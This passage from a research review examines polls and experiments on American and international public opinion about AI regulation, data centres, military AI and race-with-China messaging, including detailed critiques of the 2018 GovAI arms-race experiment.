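An August poll provides some evidence for this. Noble's firm asked 2,533 voters about the same local strain, but gave economic growth and the country's technological future as the reasons to accept it. The Center Square reported that only 22% would accept the trade-off, while 68% said communities should be able to limit data centres. The results were similar across parties. However, the August question was easier to agree with, because people only had to support letting communities limit data centres that caused a strain. Someone could support that and still want most data centres built.

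The Rainey Center, a think tank whose memo advises companies and policymakers on how to win support for data centres, used the most balanced wording, giving a drawback for each option. It told 1,010 registered voters in May 2026 that if the United States didn't build enough data centres, companies might build them in other countries, including China. In Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), 48% wanted to prioritise local concerns about electricity and water, even if companies built more data centres overseas, while 28% wanted to make building at home easier, even if local electricity demand rose. The gap between the two had doubled from 10 points in February to 20 in May.

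Democrats put local concerns first by 55% to 22% and independents by 50% to 18%, while Republicans split 39% to 39%. The Rainey Center says that among Republicans the China frame "effectively neutralizes" local concerns. That may be true, but every respondent heard the introduction about China, so the tie could equally reflect what Republicans already thought about building or regulation. When the center asked voters to rank seven priorities for data centre policy, 10% put beating China in the AI race first and 36% put it last.

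### The wordings side by side

In this table, the "cautious" option is the one that favours safety, workers or local communities over speed.

| Poll | Sponsor or publisher | Cautious option and its stated price | Racing option and its stated price | Cautious–racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute, for slower AI | Keep dangerous tools from adversaries; no price | First country with extremely powerful AI; no price | 75% cautious in each party |
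| March 2025 | Change Research | Safe and fair AI; slower innovation | Innovation and competitiveness; more risk | 62–20 |
| 2025 | Gallup and a think tank focused on competition | Safety and data rules; slower development | Fastest development; fewer rules | 80–9 |
| December 2025 | Fox News | Manage risks to the US; no price | Stay ahead of countries like China; no price | About 80–20 |
| March 2026 | Blue Rose Research, Democratic | Jobs and benefits for displaced workers; lower company profits | Outcompete the world; lost jobs | 58–20 |
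| April 2026 | Change Research | Stricter rules; China may take the lead | Protect the US lead; weaker safety rules | Majority cautious |
| May 2026 | Rainey Center, for building data centres | Protect local power and water; more built overseas | Build at home; more local electricity demand | 48–28 |
| June 2026 | The Center Square, conservative-leaning | Avoid local strain; no price | National security and competing with China; local strain | 54–29 |
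| September 2026 | Politico | Less risk from AI; the US may fall behind | Keep the lead; more risk from AI | Split |

Support for caution tends to be highest when the question states no downside, or only some delay. It is lower in the Rainey Center and Politico polls, where people had to accept that data centres would go abroad or that America might fall behind. Two polls fit this pattern less well. Only 54% favoured caution in the June Center Square poll, which stated no downside, while a majority still favoured it in Change Research's April survey despite the risk of losing to China.

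Where pollsters published exact figures, about 20% of respondents or fewer chose racing over safety or jobs. Nearly 30% chose it over concerns about local electricity and water. Many people live nowhere near a data centre and may think the strain won't affect them, while almost anyone can imagine losing a job. But the data centre questions also named China, while Blue Rose referred only to "the rest of the world", so the difference could come from the concern set against racing or from how the questions described the competition.

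### Why Trump voters divide

General worry about AI varies little by party. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe concern about the speed of development as bipartisan. The parties come apart in some of the forced choices:

| Cautious–racing | Everyone | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
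| Fox News, May 2026: public protection or innovation | 80–19 | 83% cautious | 77% cautious |
| Blue Rose Research: workers or outcompeting the world | 58–20 | 67–15 | 50–24 |
| Rainey Center: local concerns or building at home | 48–28 | 55–22 | 39–39 |
| The Center Square, June 2026: local strain or competing with China | 54–29 | 63–19 | 44–41 |

Many Trump voters worry about AI but also want to beat China. A question about whether AI is moving too fast raises only the first concern, while a question that sets caution against beating China makes them choose between the two. Pew Research Center found that Democrats care less than Republicans about leading in AI, and a Harris voter who doubts that leading matters gives up little by choosing caution. This would explain why the parties are close when a Fox News poll sets protecting the public against innovation, and far apart when a Center Square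 poll mentions China.

Some of the partisan division has nothing to do with China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a newer AI Policy Institute poll in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release. Blue Rose found that 22% of Trump voters, compared with 8% of Harris voters, wanted no government intervention to protect people from losing jobs to AI.

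Doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI are a less likely cause, since Pew Research Center (2025) found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate it effectively. Republicans may want fewer rules in general, or they may expect Trump's administration to handle AI well without new ones.

Republicans and Democrats also disagree about AI itself. In April 2026 Fox News found that 53% of Republicans, and 57% of those who identify with the MAGA movement, had a favourable view of it, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. Republican politicians are also giving their voters conflicting messages about data centres. Trump promotes them as a national project, but Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, has begun to push back against them. Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, has mocked his opponent as "Data Center David".

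### Whether people believe the trade-off

A voter who chooses strict rules over America's lead in AI may be willing to see China win. Another may choose the same answer because they think that rules won't slow America down much, or that safer products will sell better and help it stay ahead. The second voter isn't giving anything up, but none of the questions above can distinguish the two. Similarly, someone who chooses the race over jobs may not believe that AI will eliminate jobs.

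Many people seem to reject the choice these questions offer. Gallup found that most Americans want both safety rules and the most advanced AI. In the data centre and jobs questions, between 17% and 24% said they weren't sure, and some of them may have wanted both or neither. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters from an advocacy group, offered three positions on data centres instead of two. In that survey, 29% said that communities should limit construction, 14% said that they should support it, and 42% took the third position. Forcing that 42% to pick a side would have made the result clearer but less accurate.

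Politicians and executives are the main people who say that AI rules would let China win the race, and the public doesn't trust them much on AI. In a Blue Rose poll, 67% distrusted the statement by government and technology leaders that AI will not cause widespread job losses. People may be just as suspicious of the same leaders' warnings about China, but Blue Rose didn't ask about those.

Mentioning a trade-off can also change the opinion that the pollster is trying to measure. Noble Predictive Insights' *Arizona Voters Want the Brakes Put on New Data Centers* (2026) reports that the state's voters were already sceptical of large data centres, and became more decisive when asked to weigh investment against pressure on state resources. Some may not have thought about water or power before hearing the question. Mentioning China could shift opinion in the other direction, as America's New Majority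 Project found. The questions are also vague about amounts. "Falling behind" might mean by six months or by ten years, and some people might accept a six-month lag but not a ten-year one.

Researchers at the University of Maryland instead gave people arguments for and against a treaty banning weapons that choose their own targets, then asked whether they supported it. One argument against the treaty was that giving up such weapons could give enemies the upper hand. In the end 74% supported it, down from 81% in 2024, with little difference between Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%). The treaty would also bind America's rivals, so supporters didn't have to accept falling behind unless they expected those rivals to cheat. Many probably would expect China to cheat, since 74% of people in the America's New Majority Project poll didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting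 AI.

A pollster could find out who would accept losing the lead by first asking whether people expect strict rules to put America behind China, and then looking only at those who say yes.

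## Surveys that measure people's values

Party and age only roughly predict who wants to win an AI race. Two Republicans of the same age may disagree because one cares most about national security and the other about the welfare of people everywhere. Researchers try to measure such differences directly as *value orientations*, which are people's stable rankings of broad goals such as security, achievement, tradition or the welfare of all people. These measures lead to fairly clear predictions about who should like a race message. Three large studies published in 2026 allow a partial check of these predictions against opinions about AI, though none of them showed participants a race message.

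### Schwartz's basic values

The most widely used list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten and arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. *Schwartz Value Theory*, a chapter on the model, reduces the circle to two main conflicts. One is between self-enhancement (power, achievement and hedonism) and self-transcendence, or care for others (benevolence and universalism). The other is between openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) and conservation (tradition, conformity and security). According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience both conflicts.

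Researchers usually measure these values by describing imaginary people and asking respondents how similar they are to each one. One portrait used to measure universalism describes a woman who thinks "every person in the world should be treated equally". Researchers deliberately keep political issues out of the portraits, because if a question about values mentioned the army, it would be no surprise that the answers matched people's views on defence.

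Some people say that nearly every portrait resembles them, so researchers often correct for this. *AI and My Values* (2026), which used the current 57-portrait questionnaire, averaged each person's answers for each value, then subtracted that person's average across all 57 portraits. Suppose Ann averages 5 overall and 5.5 on security, while Ben averages 3 overall and 5 on security. Ann's raw security score is higher, but security stands out more among Ben's values because his corrected score is 2 and hers is 0.5.

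Research on foreign policy gives much more support to the prediction that people who prize universalism will dislike race messages than to the prediction that people who prize achievement and power will like them because they promise victory. *Taking Foreign Policy Personally* (2015) used a January 2011 survey of 1,200 American adults to compare Schwartz's values with two attitudes. Militant internationalism, or hawkishness, is the belief that a country should rely on strength and force abroad. Cooperative internationalism is a preference for working with other countries on common problems.

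Conservation values were the best predictor of hawkishness. With everything else held at its average, moving from the 5th to the 95th percentile on conservation took a person from the 29th to the 67th percentile on hawkishness. The same move on universalism took a person from the 17th to the 70th percentile on support for cooperation. Universalists were also less hawkish.

Valuing achievement or power had little to do with how hawkish people were. Once the study adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and education, people who prized achievement were slightly more hawkish, but the link was only about a quarter as strong as the one for conservation. One explanation is that people can want to succeed without wanting their country to beat another. So the military version of the race narrative, in which losing means subjection to a rival, should appeal most to people who value security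 and order. Ambitious people may respond more to the version about companies, but the foreign policy research doesn't cover that.

People who valued universalism, or concern for everyone, tended to be less hawkish, while those who valued benevolence, or concern for the people close to them, tended to be somewhat more hawkish. Someone devoted to family and neighbours may want America to win the AI race for their sake. Combining the two values into a single "care" score could hide this difference.

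Conservation values were also linked to isolationism, the wish to stay out of other countries' affairs, though less strongly than to hawkishness. A person who values security might therefore hear that China is racing ahead and conclude that America should keep out of it. The survey is from 2011, long before most Americans had heard of an AI race. However, people in it who knew little about politics connected their values to foreign policy just as well as people who knew a lot. If the same is true of AI, values would affect how even poorly informed people respond to a race message.

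### Moral foundations and hawk–dove scales

Moral foundations theory says that people judge right and wrong mainly by considering care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Researchers ask people how much each of these matters to them. Kertzer and colleagues found in 2014 that people who stressed care and fairness tended to support international cooperation, while those who stressed loyalty, authority, and purity tended to be hawkish.

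The usual race message appeals to people's loyalty to their own country against another, so those who stress loyalty should like it more than those who stress care or fairness do. But this prediction depends on the wording. A politician could also argue that America must win so that its AI cures diseases first, which is partly an appeal to care.

Of these measures, hawk–dove scales are the closest to the race narrative. They distinguish hawks, who think that strength keeps the peace and signs of weakness invite attack, from doves, who worry that shows of strength frighten the other side and make conflict more likely. A message that America must stay ahead of China in AI or be at its mercy follows the hawks' reasoning, so hawks should find it convincing. Doves should be more open to the reply that racing makes both countries less safe.

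Because hawkishness is so close to attitudes toward military AI, it predicts them well but explains them less well. Someone who agrees that their country needs a strong military has already given much of their answer to a question about military AI.

### Opinions of AI in 24 countries

The broadest evidence on values and AI comes from *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), which analysed 40,960 interviews from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and social attitudes. The interviews took place in 24 countries and territories, including the United States, Japan, Nigeria and Indonesia, but not China. When asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, about 57% of those who chose either answer said it was good.

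Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict this answer from other items in the survey. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better. People also tended to think better of AI if they were comfortable with experts making decisions, had a university education or were open to immigration. Views of China were a leading predictor in only a few places.

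They also sorted people into eleven profiles based on their values and social position, but not their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2% among "secular private-choice individualists", who are liberal about private life and have less confidence in institutions. Favourability didn't consistently follow how religious or secular a profile was. Three other religious or traditional profiles were above 60%, while the very secular "cosmopolitan choice liberals" were at 54.1%.

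Differences between profiles explain only 0.7% of the variation in people's answers, so knowing someone's profile barely helps predict whether they like AI. A campaign that divided its audience into these groups would find many people who like AI and many who dislike it in each group.

The same value could also have different links with AI in different places. Flanders and Nungsari put the 24 samples into three groups with similar values:

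| Group | Favourable to AI | Difference linked to greater optimism about science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious-traditional (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco) | 65.7% | No clear link |
| Mixed (10 countries, including Kenya, Pakistan and Peru) | 57.3% | +8.0 points |
| Secular and liberal (10 countries and territories, including the US, Japan and Sweden) | 61.0% | +14.3 points |

The last column compares people one standard deviation apart in their optimism about science, a fairly ordinary difference between two people in the same country. In the third group, people who were more optimistic about science were much more likely to view AI favourably. The first group had the most favourable view of AI and the least optimism about science. Its favourability figure excludes people who had never heard of AI, so it may overstate how welcome AI is there.

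Liberal views on matters such as marriage and contraception were associated with a favourable opinion of AI in the first two groups but not in the third. This contrast is less certain, because it did not hold up when Flanders and Nungsari kept only the 16 samples whose interviews began in 2024. Several differences between the profiles also disappeared when they constructed the profiles differently. The differences in how strongly optimism about science was linked to opinion of AI held up in all of these checks.

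People can want their country to win a race for AI without liking AI, just as they can dislike nuclear weapons and want their country to keep them. In the profile most hostile to immigrants and other outsiders, only 51.1% had a favourable view of AI, but some of the rest may still want their country to have more of it than its rivals. If even a belief in scientific progress has a strong link with opinions of AI in one group of countries and no clear link in another, an American finding about values and race messages might not hold in Indonesia.

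### Hawks, fear of AI and military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey about AI that included a hawk–dove scale. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. For the scale, Ipsos asked them whether war is sometimes necessary to protect national interests, whether a country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics, whether it should do everything it can, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states, and whether force is never justified.

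Respondents then rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. One of the mildest was searching satellite images for enemy supply routes. The most extreme, a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, was the least popular in every country.

As expected, more hawkish people were more supportive of military AI. Each extra point on the seven-point hawkishness scale went with 0.17 points more support, also on a seven-point scale, and the link was fairly similar across countries. Belief in the benefits of AI for society was more strongly linked to support, at 0.45 points. Many people seem to judge military AI largely by what they think of AI in general, so a race message about weapons may do better with an audience that already likes the technology.

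Jungherr and colleagues had also predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would be less willing to let the military use it, but they found the opposite. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, among people who were alike in their hawkishness, their view of AI's benefits and the other factors in the analysis. The risks were job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

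One proposed explanation is the security dilemma, in which each country arms itself because it fears others will. A person may think AI is dangerous and conclude that it would be even more dangerous if only the enemy had it. Many race messages rely on this reasoning. If this explanation is right, warnings about powerful AI could make some people more eager to race.

They also suggest that people who rate the risks highly may simply see AI as important. Someone who expects AI to change everything, for good and ill, may assume that armies will need it. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings whatever the question, which would produce positive links between largely unrelated scales. Confidence in international rules and cooperation also had an unexpected positive link with support for military AI, which fits this explanation. The correction that researchers use for Schwartz's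 portraits would help to test it. The link between perceived risk and support for military AI is small, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

The survey also asked how far people trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Distrust of China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries, even the United States and Taiwan. Race messages often appeal to suspicion of China to make people want more AI. Many people don't seem to connect the two on their own, though a message that names China might still lead them to.

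### Choosing between packages of rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied what people want from AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a *conjoint experiment*, which showed people pairs of invented packages of AI rules whose features varied at random. Each package aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

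One respondent might have to choose between a package of safety rules that governments write for one country and a package of innovation rules that companies write for the world. Researchers couldn't tell from that choice alone which feature mattered. But each person judged nine pairs, for more than 128,000 choices in all, and safety packages came with every combination of the other features about equally often. If people still chose safety packages more often, the focus on safety must have made the difference.

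People chose packages aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than packages aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It was widest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to distinguish from chance. Before the questions about warfare, respondents read that AI could bring a battlefield advantage as well as dangers. They preferred safety about as strongly in these questions as in those about work and policing.

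The result agrees with polls in which Americans preferred caution to speed, and it shares one of their weaknesses. None of the packages included a warning that a rival might take the lead, so people could choose safety without accepting that their country would fall behind.

People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety. This can be consistent with the finding that people who see more risk are more supportive of military AI, because a person can want strict rules for AI at home and still want the army to have it. Gallup similarly found that most Americans wanted both safety rules and the most advanced AI.

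Left–right ideology had no significant link with support for regulating AI, and it made little difference to which packages people chose. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the party gaps in American polls, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three economic questions, on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. A Republican and a Democrat can differ over China without differing much on those questions. American party gaps are also widest in questions that mention China, and these packages named no rival.

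Ideology may matter more for other questions about AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that right-leaning members of the public were less supportive of governments passing regulation now. But that survey asked about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, a much stranger subject than AI in the workplace.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. Those who agreed preferred international rules for AI to national ones, while those who disagreed had almost no preference. Overall, respondents favoured international rules in five of the seven countries surveyed. The exceptions were the two countries in the supposed race: respondents in the United States had no clear preference, and those in China preferred national rules.

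### From values to the effect of a message

The prediction about hawks has the best support, at least for military AI. The evidence on universalism is indirect. People who favour international cooperation want international rules for AI, but none of the three studies used Schwartz's portraits or a moral foundations questionnaire. The idea that ambitious people will like the race has the weakest support, because achievement values barely predicted hawkishness and these studies didn't compare achievement values with opinions about AI.

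Even a strong link between a value and an attitude doesn't show how a race message affects people who hold that value. Suppose 80% of hawks and 30% of doves want the government to speed up AI development. After a race message, the figures might be 82% and 40%. Hawks would still be much more supportive, but support would have risen by 10 points among doves and only 2 among hawks, perhaps because most hawks already believed the message. Support among doves could also have fallen to 20% because the message annoyed them. A survey without a message would produce the same results in both cases.

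To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure people's values and then show a race message to a random half of them. None of the three studies did both. The order matters because hawkishness may be less stable than researchers assume when they use these scales. *Hawks Become Us*, which draws on five surveys in the United States, China and Russia and an experiment on Americans, found that a sense of national power makes even doves more hawkish. A message that America is winning the AI race might have this effect. If researchers measured hawkishness only afterwards, they could mistake some doves persuaded by the message for people who were already hawks.

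## Randomised tests of race messages about AI

The most direct randomised test of race messages about AI dates from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. Its comparison group also read that an AI arms race was beginning.

### An arms race experiment on the American public

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed the experiment at the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports answers from 2,000 American adults, whom the polling company YouGov selected to match the population. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

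All participants first read the same short passage, reprinted in GovAI's *Appendix B*. It said leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. YouGov then randomly divided participants into four groups of about 500. The control group read nothing more, and each of the other three read one further message.

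The nationalist message described military and technology leaders who wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The danger message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't control, and that accidents could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's prediction that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity" message gave the same warning about accidents but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but thought that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world."

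People then rated two statements, in random order, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so it doesn't fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could mean joint work between research labs or common safety standards.

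| Group | Invest in military AI: agree / disagree | Average score | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control (opening passage only) | 49% / 14% | 0.61 | 49% / 16% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist message | 48% / 17% | 0.54 | 46% / 19% | 0.46 |
| Danger message | 46% / 20% | 0.45 | 50% / 16% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity message | 50% / 13% | 0.60 | 51% / 15% | 0.60 |

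The average scores are calculated from the published answers. As in the original analysis, people who answered "don't know" (about 13%) count as average.

### One clear effect

Only the danger message had a clear effect, which was to lower support for military investment. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the report's web edition, puts the drop at 27%. The share who agreed fell by 3 percentage points and the share who disagreed rose by 6, so the 27% does not mean that a quarter of supporters changed their minds or that support fell by 27 points.

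The 27% appears to be the fall in the average score, from 0.61 to 0.45, divided by 0.61. A percentage like this depends on where zero is on the scale. If Zhang and Dafoe had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or about 5%. The report's summary says that the message "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description.

The drop of 0.17 points is also not far above the margin of error, which is roughly 0.14 points for a difference between two average scores with groups of this size. Zhang and Dafoe compared three messages with the control group on two statements, making six comparisons. If no message had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one of six independent comparisons would pass the usual test of significance. Zhang and Dafoe corrected for this problem in two other parts of the survey but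 don't describe a correction here.

The wording of the messages is another reason for caution. The danger and common humanity messages contained an identical paragraph about catastrophic accidents and differed only in the quotation that followed. If the paragraph had caused the drop, support should have fallen in both groups, but it barely moved in the common humanity group. Musk's talk of world war may have had more influence than the paragraph, or Hawking's more hopeful ending may have offset the paragraph's effect. Some people may also have cared more about who was speaking than about what he predicted. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the speaker and the argument changed together.

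The nationalist message is the closest of the three to the race narrative politicians use, but it didn't raise support for military investment. Support was slightly lower than in the control group, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Given that margin, the message is unlikely to have raised average support by more than about 0.06 points on a scale four points wide. With a group of 500, the experiment would probably have detected a strong effect, so the small sample doesn't fully explain why it found no increase.

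### Support for both arming and cooperating

Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. People who wanted to invest in military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. This resembles the Gallup survey in which most Americans wanted both safety rules and the most advanced AI, but here each statement included a drawback.

Some of these people may have thought that a strong military would get China to negotiate. Others may have agreed with both statements because each sounded sensible. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which would raise the correlation and hide some real disagreement between hawks and doves.

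The GovAI chapter also reports that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured military investment. That is hard to reconcile with a near-zero correlation between the two views, because about 48% of the whole sample favoured investment, and the share among those who favoured cooperation should then be about the same. The 29% may be the share of all respondents who agreed with both statements, which would fit the other figures.

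Zhang and Dafoe thought that people in the danger group were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. In GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation is −0.06 in the control group, −0.03 after the nationalist message, −0.12 after the danger message and −0.01 after the common humanity message. All four are weak, and the difference between −0.06 and −0.12 could easily be due to chance in groups of 500. Zhang and Dafoe advised that future messages explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely. That is reasonable if people haven't noticed the conflict, but some may have considered that idea and rejected it.

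### The control group had already heard about the race

The treatment effect does not include the effect of text that every group reads. Suppose 40% of Americans would support more military AI if nobody mentioned a race, the opening passage raises this to 49%, and the nationalist message adds nothing. The experiment would then show no effect, even though talk of a race had raised support by 9 percentage points. The results would look the same if the opening passage had lowered support.

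Everyone had read that a race was under way, so the experiment tested only the part of the race narrative that the nationalist message added, that America must stay ahead. This addition had little effect, but the experiment can't show how the idea of a race had already affected participants.

This may explain why a conservative poll appeared to find something different. When America's New Majority Project reminded people of China, support for rapid development rose by 14 points. Repeating the question may have caused some of the rise. But the two results could both be right if merely mentioning a Chinese rival changes opinions and further argument adds little, because the control group in the 2018 experiment would already have seen that mention.

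Race language also appeared elsewhere in the survey. The statement about military investment mentioned falling behind China, and the statement about cooperation mentioned an arms race. Each person also considered five policy problems drawn at random from a list of thirteen. One of the thirteen was a US–China arms race, and its description contained the opening passage and nearly all of the paragraph about catastrophic accidents. It went to 766 people, 38% of the sample. If GovAI lists the questions in the order people answered them, a similar share of the control group had probably read most of the danger message before the experiment began, since the draw was random. This would make the groups more alike, so the true effect of the danger message may be larger than the one Zhang and Dafoe measured.

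In another part of the survey, YouGov asked half the sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. Of those asked about the United States, 46% chose "above average" or "best in the world", compared with 53% of those asked about China. Many Americans may therefore have believed that China was a serious rival before they read anything about a race. If so, they learned little from the nationalist message.

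Zhang and Dafoe don't report how the messages affected different groups. The sample included 470 Republicans and 699 Democrats, or roughly 120 Republicans and 175 Democrats for each message. With groups this small, a message's effects on Republicans and Democrats would have had to differ by about 17 points for anyone to be reasonably sure the difference was real. The survey also didn't use a hawk–dove scale or a standard values questionnaire. It therefore can't show whether race messages persuade hawks and annoy doves, or whether the nationalist message raised support in one party and lowered it in the other.

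Nobody appears to have published a replication by late 2026, and the original results may be out of date. In 2018 few people had used an AI chatbot, and about one in eight respondents said they didn't know whether they agreed with the statements. Opinions have probably hardened since then, which would make them harder to change with a short message. But AI now matters more to people's lives, so they might pay closer attention to the message.

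Newer research on technological rivalry gives some reason to expect a larger effect. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) concluded that people become more willing to bear economic costs when their country faces an adversary in a technology contest. The evidence on costs comes from Taiwan and concerns semiconductors. People in Taiwan live under a direct threat from China and depend on the chip industry, so they may respond more strongly than Americans reading about AI.

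### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested a competition message on politicians. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar on AI policy (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*). Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. Some told a story, some offered expert information, and some only described the think tank.

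*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the two stories. One was about growing competition between the United States and China. The other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers then counted how many offices clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

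The competition emails and the ethics emails attracted about equal interest, among both Republicans and Democrats. Using a story or expert information made more difference, raising engagement by 34% and 28% respectively compared with emails that only described the organisation. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 offices had responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to a story.

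The equal interest in competition and ethics surprised Schiff and Schiff, because policymakers so often discuss AI as a tool of innovation. It is also evidence against the idea that politicians pay attention to AI only when someone mentions China. But clicks don't measure agreement, since a legislator who thinks the race with China is a dangerous myth might open the link to see what the think tank was telling colleagues. And because every email used one frame or the other, the experiment can't show whether mentioning competition attracted more or less interest than mentioning neither subject.

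State legislators also differ from the general public in that they work in politics, many have staff who read their email, and they may look for information on any subject that could come up for a vote. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, and so were offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Someone with little time for politics and no vote to prepare for might react differently to the same two stories.

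The similarity between the parties may not have lasted either. Schiff returned to the subject in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, with a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It started from the premise that early AI policy had looked bipartisan but later events had put this in doubt. If the parties have since taken different sides on AI, an email about beating China might now appeal more to one of them.

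### How much other AI messages move people

Experiments on other messages about AI help show whether the effects in the 2018 experiment were unusually small. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One group read a "social progress" sentence, which said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both, and a fourth read only the definition of AI that everyone received.

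The researchers combined opinions on developing, funding and banning AI into a score from 0 to 4. The average was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one and 2.50 in the control group, which read neither. The first two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. A campaign that compared only the two sentences might conclude that its message worked, even though there was no clear evidence that it worked better than no message.

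Bingaman and colleagues also showed people different pictures. The pictures had no clear effect alone, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) when people saw the hopeful sentence with images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when they saw the frightening sentence with menacing robots from films. Race messages often come with pictures, such as flags, missiles or a map of China, so a test that uses only text could miss part of their effect.

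Longer messages seem to have larger effects. In May 2024, an experiment with about 3,000 Americans used two mock news articles of just over 400 words each. A hopeful article described the benefits of AI for health, work and education, and an alarming one described its risks in the same areas. The control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, support for developing AI rose by 0.24 points after the hopeful article and fell by 0.67 after the alarming one. The alarming article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the hopeful article had no clear effect.

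| Message | Length | Opinion measured | Change from control | Change as a share of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationalist (2018) | About 100 words | Investing in military AI | −0.08 (not significant) | 2% |
| Danger of an arms race (2018) | About 80 words | Investing in military AI | −0.17 | 4% |
| Social progress (2020) | One sentence | Support for AI | +0.09 (not significant) | 2% |
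| Pandora's box (2020) | One sentence | Support for AI | −0.09 (not significant) | 2% |
| Benefits of AI (2024) | 426 words | Developing AI | +0.24 | 4% |
| Risks of AI (2024) | 405 words | Developing AI | −0.67 | 11% |

These comparisons are rough, because the questions differed and the 2018 control group had already read about an arms race. Even so, the danger message had about as much effect as one would expect from a short text. The 2024 results suggest that a full article about the race with China might have more effect than the nationalist message did.

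The 2024 figures should be discounted somewhat because the survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, and the control group had no article to skip. The two article groups therefore lost some of their less attentive members while the control group kept its own, so the groups may not have been fully comparable. A message that works on people who read it to the end will also have a smaller effect on the general public, because most people don't finish the articles they see.

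In both 2018 and 2024, the largest drop in support followed a warning about what AI might do. The nationalist message was also frightening, since it suggested that China was on course to win, but it had no clear effect. Perhaps people find accidents and lost jobs easier to imagine than the consequences of coming second. They may also be more willing to oppose something than to pay for more of it, but none of these experiments tested that.

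Researchers have continued to test messages about other aspects of AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effects on the environment. The same design would work for messages about the AI race with China.

### A race in the laboratory

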